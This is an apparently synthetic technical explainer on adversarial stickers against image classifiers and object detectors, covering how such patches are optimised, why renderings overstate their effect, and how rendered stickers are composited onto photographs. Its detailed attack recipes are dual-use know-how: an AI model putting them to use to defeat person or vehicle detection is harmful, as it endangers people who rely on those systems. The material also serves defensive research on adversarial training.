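# Training with adversarial stickers composited onto real photographs: the gap between 3D renderings and camera images, and how it is narrowed

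## Adversarial stickers and the images they are trained on

An adversarial sticker, often called an adversarial patch, is a printable pattern that covers part of an object's surface. A program computes its colours to make a vision model err. The model may be a classifier, which gives a whole image one label, or a detector, which draws boxes around the objects in an image. A sticker on a coffee mug may cause a classifier to label the mug a toaster, and one held in front of a person may prevent a detector from drawing a box around them.

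Early research on such errors used an optimiser to shift every pixel of an image file by an amount too small for a person to notice, yet large enough to change the model's answer. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead allowed a visible change of any strength, kept it inside a small area, and trained a single pattern to work on any background. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

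Changing every pixel requires access to the image between the camera and the model. Oslund, Washington and colleagues point out in *Multiview Robust Adversarial Stickers for Arbitrary Objects in the Physical World* (2022) that an attacker can hardly expect that access when the camera is physically secure. A sticker doesn't require it because it changes the scene instead. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), Wei, Tang and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model. Bending, changed light and limited camera resolution can weaken the pattern before it reaches the model, so physical attacks need larger and more visible changes than digital ones.

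### Sticker training

Sticker training means optimising the colours of the sticker while the vision model stays fixed. Ordinary machine learning does the reverse: the images stay fixed and the model's weights change. The task is to find the sticker $s$ that solves

$$\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\big[L(f_\theta(A(s,x,t)),\,y)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(s)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(s)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image of the object and $y$ is its correct label. The operator $A$ places the sticker in the image under a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over images and transformations. NPS and TV are penalties on the sticker, scaled by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces $y$ with that label and lowers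 the loss instead of raising it.

A program adjusts the sticker's colours in small steps. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) started from random colours, pasted the sticker onto photographs of pedestrians and kept the detector's weights fixed. At each step they computed how the detector's score for the people in the picture would change with each colour value in the sticker, then adjusted the colours to lower the score. This calculation requires access to the model's weights, which researchers call white-box access. Brown and colleagues found in 2017 that a sticker trained on several models at once can also work on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

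The averaging over $t$ is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) because patterns computed for one exact image stopped working after a slight change of angle or light. With EOT, the optimiser searches for colours that work on average over random changes of view, light and noise. A wider range of changes generally requires a stronger pattern. The range is a guess, since nobody can write down the true distribution of physical conditions. Athalye and colleagues trained on an approximation and 3D-printed the results. The classifier labelled their turtle a rifle in 82% of 100 photographs, and their baseball an espresso in 59%.

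*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) lists the usual transformations as rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise. Adding more transformations does not always help. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports that simulating weather during optimisation did not improve the attack and may have weakened it.

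The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Thys and colleagues take each pixel $p$ of the sticker, measure the distance from its colour to the nearest colour in a printable set $C$, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(s)=\sum_{p\in s}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

Oslund and colleagues multiply the distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. A pixel whose colour is in the set scores zero either way, but the totals are not comparable between papers. The set $C$ itself is a more serious weakness. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, object that researchers typically use a generic palette instead of measuring their printer. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, restricted the optimiser to the colours the printer had produced, and compared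 the result with a sticker limited to a uniform set of colours. The measured palette did not consistently weaken the sticker. It raised attack success on three of six segmentation models of one type (segmentation models assign a class to every pixel) and lowered it on two of four detectors, though the effect on every detector was tiny.

Total variation (TV) penalises rough patterns by adding up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels:

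$$\mathrm{TV}(s)=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(s_{i,j}-s_{i+1,j})^2+(s_{i,j}-s_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation (TV) is high for a speckled sticker and low for one with broad areas of even colour. Smoothness matters because a distant camera averages fine speckle away. The 2026 work on aerial vehicle detection found a moderate smoothness penalty essential for stickers that had to work in print. Such penalties seemed less important in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026), where EOT that took account of viewing geometry widened the range of views from which a sticker worked, while NPS and TV mainly affected printability and smoothness. But that comparison used rendered scenes, where printing could not distort the colours, so it was a weak test of the penalties.

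Finished stickers are usually judged by their attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack works. Papers differ on whether they exclude images that the model misclassifies without any sticker, which can change the rate a great deal. Oslund and colleagues count every misclassified image, and in one of their test settings the classifier misclassified a combination lock with no sticker 50.6% of the time. Covering part of an object also causes some errors by itself. In 2019 tests by Thys and colleagues, pasting a square of random noise onto people reduced the share detected from 100% to 87%, and their best trained sticker reduced it to 26%. Shrestha and colleagues compare every success rate with that of a control sticker of the same size. They report that most of the raw success against detectors came from the presence of an applied object, whatever its pattern.

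### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a defence: it trains the vision model itself on attacked images so that it resists them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. With stickers as the attack, the problem reads

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,t}\Big[\max_{s\in S}\,L(f_\theta(A(s,x,t)),\,y)\Big]$$

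The inner maximisation searches a set $S$ of allowed stickers for the one that most increases the current model's error. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the error with that sticker in view, and the two steps then repeat. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, the inner step adds a small change to every pixel instead of a sticker. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, replaced that change with a fixed-size rectangle that the simulated attacker may place anywhere in the image. Their inner step computes a new pattern for each image, whereas the sticker training described above computes one pattern for all images.

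Some sticker papers use "adversarial training" to describe the attack. Oslund and colleagues call stickers "adversarially trained", meaning that an optimiser has chosen their colours without changing the classifier. *PBCAT* (2025), which is about defending object detectors, uses the phrase for training that changes the detector's weights. The meaning in a given paper depends on whether training changes the sticker's colours (sticker training) or the model's weights (adversarial training).

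### Three sources of training images

Neither formula specifies how the operator $A$ produces a picture of an object with a sticker on it. The simplest way is to paste a flat sticker onto a photograph. Thys and colleagues automated this for photographs of people by running the detector first and placing the sticker at a fixed position relative to each box it found. For many other objects, a person has to mark the position by hand in every photograph. The surroundings, the light on the object and the camera noise are real, but marking positions by hand limits the number of views, and a flat paste cannot follow the curve of a mug. Yuan and Zhang add that a pasted sticker can still look front-facing in a view where a real one would be slanted, partly hidden or very small.

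A rendering is an image computed from a 3D model of the object, with a chosen camera and light. A program can render the object from any camera pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera relative to the object, so a thousand views require no photography. Sticker training also requires calculating how the picture changes when the sticker changes. A differentiable renderer does this by computing how each output pixel changes with the surface colours. Athalye and colleagues showed that, for one fixed pose and light, the relation can be as simple as $Mx+b$, where $x$ holds the surface colours, the matrix $M$ links points on the surface to pixels on the screen, and $b$ is the background.

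Renderings are less realistic than photographs. Athalye and colleagues set their objects against plain coloured backgrounds. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works in *RenderBender* and noted that differentiable renderers often lack simulation features, so several teams used separate, non-differentiable simulators for varied scenes and lighting. A newer technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, rebuilds a real scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs, which a renderer can then draw from new viewpoints. Yuan and Zhang used it in 2026 to test finished stickers, not to train them.

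A composite combines the other two, taking the sticker's pixels from a renderer and the rest from a photograph. A program estimates the photograph's camera pose, renders the sticker on a 3D model from that pose, and lays it into the photograph using a mask, an array that records how much of each pixel the sticker covers. The sticker follows the object's shape, and the surroundings stay real. Oslund and colleagues trained stickers this way in 2022 with only 7 to 16 photographs per object. The method still needs a 3D model and a good pose estimate, and it can only use views that someone has photographed. The sticker also looks rendered unless the program adds relighting, which changes the sticker's colours to match the photograph's light and camera response.

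### The training gap and the measurement gap

An adversarial sticker has to work in photographs of its printed copy, no matter how its training images were made. The training gap is how much less effective a sticker is on real photographs because it was trained on a different kind of image. The measurement gap is the difference between a sticker's success in simulated images and its success in real photographs.

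An invented example shows the difference between the training gap and the measurement gap. A tester trains sticker A on renderings of a mug and sticker B on composites, prints both, and takes 100 photographs of the mug with each. The model misreads the mug in 60 photographs with A and 80 with B, so A's training gap is 20 percentage points. Before printing, the tester also tried A on 100 new renderings, and the model misread 90 of them, so A's measurement gap is 30 points. If the tester had instead tried A on 100 composites and the model had misread 65, the measurement gap would have been 5 points. The training gap would still have been 20 points, because the sticker is the same.

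The figure of 20 is probably too low, because composites are not real photographs either. Getting an exact figure would require training a sticker on photographs of its own printed copies, with a new print and new photographs after every optimisation step, and hardly anyone has the resources to do that.

Published tests have found large gaps between the effects of digital and printed stickers. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), stickers inserted digitally lowered the average confidence of object detectors by 0.31, from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed stickers lowered it by only 0.07, to 0.90. Small samples can make a gap hard to establish. Shrestha and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.121 in simulation and detected no effect from printed stickers, but they ran so few physical tests that the true rate could have been as high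 as 0.133. The printed stickers may therefore have been completely ineffective or as effective as the simulated ones.

When simulated and physical tests disagree, the simulated tests usually overstate the threat. Yuan and Zhang found that flat pastes predicted high attack success in close, slanted views where the printed sticker almost never worked. This error was not apparent in the average over all views, where the success rates from flat pastes were 93.54% consistent with those from real photographs. Simulated tests can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In the 2026 aerial vehicle work, a sticker design that used the area around the vehicle was the strongest in digital tests, but a design on the vehicle itself generally did better in physical tests.

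The training gap leads to the opposite mistake. If a tester tries only stickers trained on renderings and they fail in front of the camera, the tester may pass a model that a better-trained sticker would defeat.

A defender can also train a model on the wrong adversarial images. In 2019 Wu and colleagues used simulated stickers on stop signs to attack traffic-sign classifiers trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Under the stronger attacks, even the best of these classifiers got fewer than half the signs right. Classifiers trained against adversarial rectangles got over 90% right if the training had tried every position for the rectangle, and about 85% if it had used a faster search. The classifiers trained on small changes had done much better against attacks of that kind, so the mismatch between training and attack probably explains their poor results on stickers. The mismatch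 may matter less for detectors. *PBCAT* reports that training detectors against small whole-image changes also gave them some protection against sticker-like attacks.

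## Why stickers trained on renderings weaken in real photographs

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated and real images as two distributions. One contains every image the simulator can produce over its range of views and lighting, and the other contains every image a camera could record in the real world. Simulated and real images differ at each step between the sticker file and the pixels that reach the model. Much of the evidence comes from research on adversarial camouflage, which covers most of a vehicle instead of a small area. Researchers compute it with the same kinds of renderer they use for stickers.

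### Printed colour

A renderer uses the sticker's colours exactly as the file stores them. A printer can't produce all of those colours, and it reproduces the rest with some error. A penalty on unprintable colours avoids the worst cases, but the renderer still shows the intended colour instead of the printed one. The model therefore receives different colours in a photograph than in a rendering, often with weaker contrast between neighbouring areas.

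*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (January 2025) reports an experiment on how far colours shift when stickers are printed and photographed. The researchers printed three stickers on an industrial printer and photographed each with a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera. On average, 99.34% of the pixels in the photographed stickers differed from the original files.

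That figure includes any pixel whose value changed, even by a single step, so it is less dramatic than it sounds. The largest change in each comparison averaged 221 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. Some pixels had changed a great deal, although a slight misalignment at the edge of a shape could also cause changes that large. The experiment can't isolate the printer's effect, because the room's lighting and each camera's processing also affected the photographs.

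An attacker can avoid part of the problem by not altering the sticker's colours. In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) attacked face recognition with ordinary stickers and optimised only their position and rotation, which they consider less sensitive to printing losses and colour distortion.

### Shape, surface and light

The renderer's 3D model only approximates the object. If a modeled mug is slightly too narrow or lacks a seam, the rendered sticker bends and stretches in the wrong places. A real sticker may also wrinkle or lift at an edge. Parts of the pattern then appear in the photograph at sizes and angles that were absent from training.

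When a renderer is not differentiable, some camouflage methods train a neural network to imitate it and then optimise the pattern through the network. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) notes that the images the network predicts differ from the ones the renderer would produce. The pattern therefore has to work in real photographs despite errors from both the network and the renderer.

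Surface and light matter because a camera records the light leaving an object, which depends on more than the object's colour. For one colour channel, a simplified account of the light from a point on a sticker is

$$I=\rho E+R$$

where $\rho$ is the share of light that the printed surface scatters, $E$ is the light falling on it, and $R$ is any mirror-like reflection. Two neighbouring areas with values $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ differ by $(\rho_1-\rho_2)E$, so halving the light halves every contrast in the pattern unless the camera compensates. A reflection brightens both areas equally. The difference between them survives until the camera reaches its maximum brightness, at which point that part of the pattern turns white. Reflections also move across the sticker as the camera moves.

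According to Lou and colleagues, earlier methods typically ignored or idealised the surrounding light and neglected the camouflage's material. In terms of the equation, a renderer that holds $E$ constant and omits $R$ trains the sticker on contrasts that a camera may never record.

Adding these effects afterwards is difficult. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) criticises methods that account for the environment only after the 2D image is finished. Changing the brightness of a finished picture affects the sunny and shaded sides of a car alike, whereas real light affects them differently.

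*CNCA* (2024) reports that its differentiable renderer reproduced the effects of the environment on a car's surface poorly, so the method uses a second network to add them. That network was trained on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, so it probably reproduces the simulator's lighting, including any errors. Better tools would help, but Hull and colleagues found a lack of software that could control light realistically across a whole scene.

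Lou and colleagues measured how much a better model of light and material contributed to their camouflage. They scored six detectors by average precision, a 0-to-1 measure of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The average score was 0.068 with the full method and 0.126 without the part that separates surface colour from light. The test images came from the CARLA simulator, so the result can't show how closely the improved lighting matched real light.

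### Background, lens and sensor

Renderings often place the object in front of a plain colour or a synthetic scene. A vision model's answer depends on the surroundings as well as the object, so a sticker that dominates the answer against an empty background may have less influence on a cluttered desk. The object can also clash with its background, as when a brightly lit car stands in a dull street.

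Rebuilding the background from photographs does not necessarily solve this. When Lou and colleagues tried to recover the shapes, materials and lighting of an entire outdoor scene, the outer regions appeared in too few photographs, and errors there grew until the reconstruction failed. They instead rebuilt only the object and used an image-translation network to adjust the lighting of the photographed background. Without the lighting adjustment, average precision in their simulator tests rose from 0.068 to 0.107, meaning the camouflage was weaker.

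The last differences come from the camera. A basic renderer produces the same sharp, noise-free image every time. A real camera blurs the image slightly, adds noise and averages the light that falls on each pixel. As the camera moves away, each pixel covers more of the sticker and neighbouring colours mix. Fine red and green squares, for example, become a single brownish area. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes the same loss of detail when software resizes an image before passing it to the model.

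*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises rough patterns for this reason. Removing the penalty lowered the camouflage's success by 13 to 14 percentage points even in a simulator, where the camera's distance varied from 5 to 40 metres. But a pattern can also be too coarse. The stickers in the work on optimised clusters were made up of areas of even colour, and those with fewer than about 1,000 areas had little effect on the detector.

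The same researchers then showed their stickers on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures and moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres away. The stickers generally weakened with distance, but the results had large spikes at some distances. Ink can't explain the spikes because nothing was printed. The researchers suspect the light in the room and losses in the imaging process.

A second experiment in the January 2025 paper measured how much a camera's images of an unchanging scene vary. Each of the three cameras took four pictures of the same laboratory scene, 30 seconds apart. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next, with individual comparisons ranging from 68% to 90%. During digital training, by contrast, everything except the sticker stays identical from one step to the next.

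The percentage again includes even the smallest possible changes. The largest change in each comparison averaged 75, about a third of the figure for printed stickers. The researchers attribute the changes to environmental noise, but the sensor, automatic exposure and image compression could also have contributed. Neither experiment tested whether the pixel differences changed a detector's output, so the experiments show possible causes of failure but not how much each one matters.

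The paper's attack tests give a better idea of how much printing and photographing a sticker can weaken it. The researchers trained the stickers on photographs from the same camera they used to photograph the printed copies. Since the object and background were already real during training, any weakening probably came mainly from printing, placement, the light on the sticker and camera noise.

Printing and photographing the stickers removed at least three quarters of their effect on both detectors tested, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. YOLOv3 was even more confident about a potted plant with the printed sticker (0.87) than without it (0.81).

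The researchers trained stickers in the physical world using a projector, and they conclude that sticker training must take place there. Tests on two detectors and five objects are too limited to support that claim, but they do suggest that using real photographs of the object and background will not prevent every loss of effectiveness.

### Why an optimised sticker loses more than an ordinary object

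A rendered mug also has the wrong light, background and lens, yet a good classifier usually recognises both the rendering and the real mug. The mug wasn't designed to suit a renderer. Its outline, handle and shading all help to identify it, so if one is rendered wrongly, the classifier can still use the others.

A trained sticker, by contrast, is the product of a long search on rendered images. Let $J_p(s)$ be the average effect of sticker $s$ on renderings and $J_q(s)$ its average effect on photographs of the printed copy. Then

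$$J_p(s)=J_q(s)+e(s)$$

where $e(s)$ is the amount by which the renderings overstate the sticker's effect. For any one sticker, $e(s)$ is its measurement gap. Training on renderings maximises the sum, and it makes no difference to the optimiser whether an improvement comes from a real weakness in the vision model or from an error in the renderer.

Suppose one sticker fools a model in 70% of photographs and 75% of renderings, while another fools it in 50% of photographs and 90% of renderings. An optimiser that uses renderings selects the second, although the first works better in photographs. The search can find such stickers because it has many values to adjust. The camouflage of Liu and colleagues, for example, is a texture of 512 by 512 pixels, with about 786,000 adjustable colour values.

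An earlier version of Lou and colleagues' method had this problem. It used 3D Gaussian splatting, which stores a colour for each blob that can vary with the viewing direction. This helps reproduce highlights, but the optimiser altered those colours too, so the camouflage showed different patterns from different sides, which a single printed pattern cannot do. The later version optimises only the surface colour, which stays the same from every direction.

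Averaging over random transformations removes some of these false gains. But if the renderer never draws reflections, none of the transformed images will contain them, so a sticker that only works without reflections will still work throughout training.

Lou and colleagues also compared a 1:24 model car with and without printed camouflage from several methods. They took about 1,200 photographs for each method, under strong, normal and low light. Without camouflage, YOLOv3's average precision hardly changed, at 0.909 in strong light, 0.913 in normal light and 0.917 in low light. With camouflage from a 2025 method called GCAC, it was 0.635, 0.235 and 0.815. The lighting therefore changed the camouflage's effect much more than it changed detection of the plain car.

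R-PGA, whose training includes changes in lighting, was steadier, but the detector's score against it was still higher in low light (0.364) than in normal light (0.185). GCAC had been more effective than ACTIVE, a method from 2023, in the simulator, but ACTIVE was much more effective on the model car.

### A bound on the loss

The same notation gives a limit on how much training on renderings can cost. Let $s_p$ be the best sticker on renderings and $s_q$ the best on photographs. On renderings, $s_p$ does at least as well as $s_q$, so

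$$J_q(s_p)+e(s_p)\;\ge\;J_q(s_q)+e(s_q)$$

Moving the terms around gives

$$J_q(s_q)-J_q(s_p)\;\le\;e(s_p)-e(s_q)$$

The left side is the training gap, and the right side is the difference between the two stickers' measurement gaps. Now let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $J_p$ and $J_q$, in either direction, over all allowed stickers. Then $e(s_p)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ and $e(s_q)$ is at least $-\varepsilon$, so

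$$J_q(s_q)-J_q(s_p)\;\le\;2\varepsilon$$

If every sticker's effect on renderings were within $\varepsilon = 5$ percentage points of its effect in real photographs, the best sticker on renderings would be at most $2\varepsilon = 10$ points weaker in photographs than the best possible sticker. This assumes that the optimiser finds the best sticker on renderings. If it falls short by $\delta$, the limit becomes $2\varepsilon+\delta$.

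The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. If the two stickers in the earlier example were the only ones allowed, $\varepsilon$ would be 40 points and the bound 80, but the loss would be 20. The loss can even be zero when $\varepsilon$ is large. If every sticker's success were 40 points lower in photographs, the stickers' ranking would stay the same and training on renderings would still select the best one. Training on renderings can select a worse sticker when rendering inflates the success of some stickers more than others.

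A tester also cannot measure $\varepsilon$, because that would require printing every possible sticker. The largest difference measured on a few printed stickers is only a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, so it does not limit the loss.

### Simulated and printed camouflage on a model car

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues compared simulated and physical results. They trained a car camouflage on four detectors at once, using images from 60 locations in CARLA, and tested it in 20 others. Their renderer modelled both direct light and light reflected from the surroundings. They also put the printed camouflage on a 1:18 model car and photographed it from various angles and distances under different conditions. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%.

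| Detectors | Success in the simulator | Success on the model car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four detectors used in training | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.10 points |
| Detectors based on convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.32 points |
| Detectors based on vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.36 points |

In real photographs, stickers trained on renderings weakened by a similar amount against convolutional networks, which process an image with small sliding filters, and vision transformers, which divide it into tiles and compare them. The weakening is therefore probably not specific to one type of detector.

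Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to CARLA not precisely reproducing the places where they photographed the model car. That is plausible, but they did not test it by building a matching scene and repeating the comparison. The ink, the printed material, the camera and the size of the car also changed, and any of these could account for part of the drop.

The differences of 9 to 11 points are measurement gaps, so they don't show whether training on more realistic images would have produced a stronger camouflage. Oslund and colleagues examined that question for stickers by comparing renderings with composites.

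## How a rendered sticker is composited onto a photograph

The pipeline Oslund and colleagues published in 2022 keeps each photograph and renders only the sticker. Most of the work is placing and shaping the sticker correctly in every view.

Pasting a sticker in the wrong shape can badly distort the results. Yuan and Zhang found that in close, slanted views, flat pastes predicted an attack success rate of 59.85%, but the printed stickers achieved 0.19%.

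### Finding the camera pose from a silhouette

Oslund and colleagues start from a few photographs of the object and a 3D reconstruction of it. The reconstruction consists of a shape and a texture, which is a flat image of the surface colours that wraps around the shape. The sticker is a small region of this texture, and a mask stops the optimiser from changing colours outside it.

To find the camera pose of a photograph, the program starts from an estimated camera position, renders the object's silhouette from there and compares it with the silhouette in the photograph. It then uses Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, to move the virtual camera slightly and reduce the mismatch, and repeats these steps until the two silhouettes fit. The position is given by the distance $\rho$ from the object and two angles, $\theta$ and $\phi$.

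Comparing silhouettes leaves out colour, light and shading, which a renderer reproduces imperfectly. If the optimiser compared full pictures, it might move the camera to the wrong place just to make the shading match.

PyTorch3D's *camera position optimization with differentiable rendering*, a tutorial for the software library that Oslund and colleagues used, demonstrates the method on a teapot. It minimises

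$$E(c)=\sum_p\big(S_p(c)-B_p\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the camera position and $S_p(c)$ is the value of the rendered silhouette at pixel $p$. $B_p$ is 1 if the object covers that pixel in the reference picture and 0 if it does not. The tutorial obtains $B$ by marking every pixel that isn't white, which works only against a white background. Oslund and colleagues used an edited copy of each photograph for this step, presumably with the background removed, and kept the unedited photograph for training.

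The rendered silhouette needs a soft outline. If every pixel were either 0 or 1, a tiny camera movement would leave nearly all of them unchanged, and the optimiser would have no useful gradient. The tutorial *Object pose estimation* for Mitsuba, another differentiable renderer, describes the outline as a discontinuity that moves with the object and needs special treatment.

*Analytical Derivatives for Differentiable Renderer* (Wu and Jiang, 2019) defines a pixel's value as an average over its area. If the object fully covers a pixel in the photograph but the rendered silhouette covers only 30% of it, the squared error is $0.7^2=0.49$. If a small camera movement raises the coverage to 40%, the error falls to $0.6^2=0.36$, so the optimiser can detect the improvement even though the outline has moved by only a tenth of a pixel.

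Wu and Jiang recovered 3D poses from silhouettes alone, but they used several viewpoints of the same subject. The pipeline of Oslund and colleagues fits one photograph at a time, and a single silhouette can match more than one pose. If a mug's handle is hidden behind it, the mug can turn a long way without its outline changing. The silhouettes can then match perfectly even when the sticker is too far left or right.

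The starting guess also matters. *Image-based Pose Estimation and Shape Reconstruction for Robot Manipulators* (2023), which uses the same library to locate robot arms, reports that a poor start can leave the optimiser stuck in a local minimum, a position that is wrong but better than any close to it. The method adds two terms to the silhouette error, one of which controls the size of the rendered silhouette to keep the virtual camera from getting too near or too far away.

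A complete camera pose also needs six numbers, three for position and three for direction, but $\rho$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ supply only three. The PyTorch3D tutorial sets the rest by assuming that the camera always points at the centre of the 3D model and never tilts sideways. If the photographer held the camera at a slant or left the mug near the edge of the frame, no choice of $\rho$, $\theta$ and $\phi$ will fit exactly. Oslund and colleagues ask for better pose estimation, particularly for the rough 3D models that people can make with a phone.

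### Masks and the composite formula

Once the program has a pose, it renders the textured object from that position and makes two masks. $M_P$ exposes the sticker and hides everything else, and $M_B$ does the opposite. The training image is

$$t_r=Y\odot M_P+(t+N_R)\odot M_B$$

where $Y$ is the rendering, $t$ is the photograph, $N_R$ is random noise, and $\odot$ means that the program multiplies the images pixel by pixel. All colours lie between 0 and 1. The program clamps the result to that range, so a pixel that the noise raises to 1.01 becomes 1.

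$Y$ shows the whole object, but $M_P$ discards everything except the sticker. Colour errors on the rest of the 3D model therefore never appear in the training image, but errors in the model's shape still distort the sticker.

The noise at each pixel is a new random value between −0.025 and 0.025, at most about six steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, which is hard to see. The noise probably helps because the pipeline has so few photographs. Without it, the same background pixels would appear repeatedly, and the optimiser could adapt the sticker to accidental details in them.

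Oslund and colleagues add the noise only to the photograph, which already contains real camera noise. The rendered sticker has none, so it is the least noisy part of the image. A camera photographing a real sticker would add noise to both the sticker and the scene around it.

The program also shifts the camera position slightly at random before it makes the masks. The photograph doesn't change, so the sticker lands in a slightly different place on the object. Oslund and colleagues do this because nobody can attach a printed sticker in exactly the planned position. The shifts should also make the sticker less sensitive to small errors in the estimated pose, since it is optimised over many alignments.

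The rendering and the masks need to use the same shifted position. If only the masks moved, they would cut off one edge of the sticker and expose a thin strip of the rendered mug at the opposite edge.

Shifting the virtual camera imitates some mistakes in attaching a sticker by changing its position, size and slant, but it doesn't produce wrinkles, air bubbles or lifted corners. It also doesn't create a new view of the object, because the photograph stays the same.

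### One pixel at a time

For example, a grey sticker might have a brightness of 0.80 and the photograph a brightness of 0.40, with noise of +0.02. Inside the sticker, $M_P=1$ and $M_B=0$, so the composite has the sticker's brightness, 0.80. Outside it, $M_P=0$ and $M_B=1$, so the composite's brightness is $0.40+0.02=0.42$.

If the sticker covers 60% of a pixel at its edge, the published formula would set that pixel to either 0.80 or 0.42, because its masks either cover a pixel or expose it. A camera would record a mixture of the two, because it averages the light over each pixel.

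A soft mask reproduces the mixture by storing the share of the pixel that the sticker covers. This is an addition to the formula of Oslund and colleagues. With $M_P=0.6$ and $M_B=0.4$, the edge pixel becomes

$$0.6\times0.80+0.4\times0.42=0.648$$

A program can estimate the share by testing many points within the pixel and counting how many fall on the sticker.

| Pixel | $M_P$ | $M_B$ | Brightness in the composite | Change if the sticker brightens by 0.01 |
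|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the sticker | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| Outside the sticker | 0 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Edge, hard mask that covers it | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| Edge, soft mask | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.648 | 0.006 |

Compositing with a soft mask is a form of alpha blending, which mixes two layers of an image in fixed proportions. *Deep Image Blending* (2019) notes that alpha blending can produce a ghost effect, where both layers show through in the same area. A mask avoids this if it is soft only in the pixels that the sticker's edge crosses. If it faded over ten or twenty pixels, the sticker would have a translucent border, unlike a real paper sticker.

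### Where the gradient goes

The last column of the table is the key to sticker training. The optimiser needs the gradient of the loss: a list of numbers that describes how much the loss would change with each colour value in the sticker. For one such value $s_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\sum_p\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_{r,p}}\;M_{P,p}\;\frac{\partial Y_p}{\partial s_j}$$

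The sum runs over all pixels $p$ of the composite. The differentiable renderer supplies the right-hand factor, which describes how a rendered pixel depends on the sticker colour. The middle factor is the mask, which is 1 inside the sticker, 0 outside and 0.6 on the edge pixel in the example, so that pixel contributes 60% as much to the sum as it would if the sticker covered it completely.

The photograph doesn't appear directly in the formula, because changing the sticker's colours doesn't change the photograph. It still affects the factor on the left, which describes how the vision model's loss responds to each pixel of the composite and so depends on the whole image. Training therefore adapts the sticker's colours to real surroundings.

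The background can come from almost any source because no gradient has to pass through it. Two studies of robots that act on camera images use a simulator to render the background. The simulators can render realistic scenes but cannot compute gradients, so *Beyond the Patch* (2026) renders the adversarial object separately with a differentiable renderer and combines the two images using a binary mask. *Tex3D* (2026) does the same with the physics simulator MuJoCo, and has to match the settings of the two renderers so that the object fits the scene. Lou and colleagues apply similar masking to objects reconstructed from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting.

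The renderer's factor can be zero for much of the sticker. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) explains that a renderer looks up colours only at certain points of the texture, which become sparse when the object is far away. Suppose a sticker has 200 by 200 colour points but fills only 50 by 50 pixels of a photograph. If each pixel takes its colour from a different point, only 2,500 of the 40,000 points receive a gradient from that photograph.

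The 2025 method fills the gaps by giving each missed point the gradient of a nearby point that the renderer used. Missed points with no such neighbour within a set distance still receive no gradient. The method was designed for vehicle camouflage seen from varying distances, but the same gaps can occur in any composite where the sticker is small.

Oslund and colleagues train only on photographs that the classifier labels correctly without a sticker. An image that the classifier already gets wrong would be a poor guide to which colours cause errors.

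The pipeline uses the renderer for two separate optimisations. Before training, it adjusts the camera positions to fit the photographs. During training, it keeps those positions fixed, apart from the small random shifts, and adjusts the sticker's colours. If it adjusted both at once, the optimiser could improve its score by moving the sticker to a position where no one will attach it.

### Stickers on photographs of faces

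Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar design two years earlier, after trying to render the entire image. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* describes their method, FaceAdv, which places several stickers on a photograph of a person's face. The team reconstructed the face with R-Net, a neural network that estimates its 3D shape, surface colours, lighting and camera view from a single photograph.

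The first approach was to add the stickers to the reconstructed surface and render the whole face, but this lost details such as wrinkles. A face recognition model has to distinguish people by such small differences. If the rendered face no longer looks enough like the person, the model may fail to recognise it for that reason alone, and the optimisation would wrongly count the failure as an effect of the sticker.

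Shen and colleagues then replaced the face's surface colours with a black image that was white only where the stickers belonged. They rendered it from the estimated viewpoint to find where each sticker should appear in the photograph and how the face would bend it. The program drew the stickers there and laid them over the original photograph, so the reconstructed face no longer replaced the real one.

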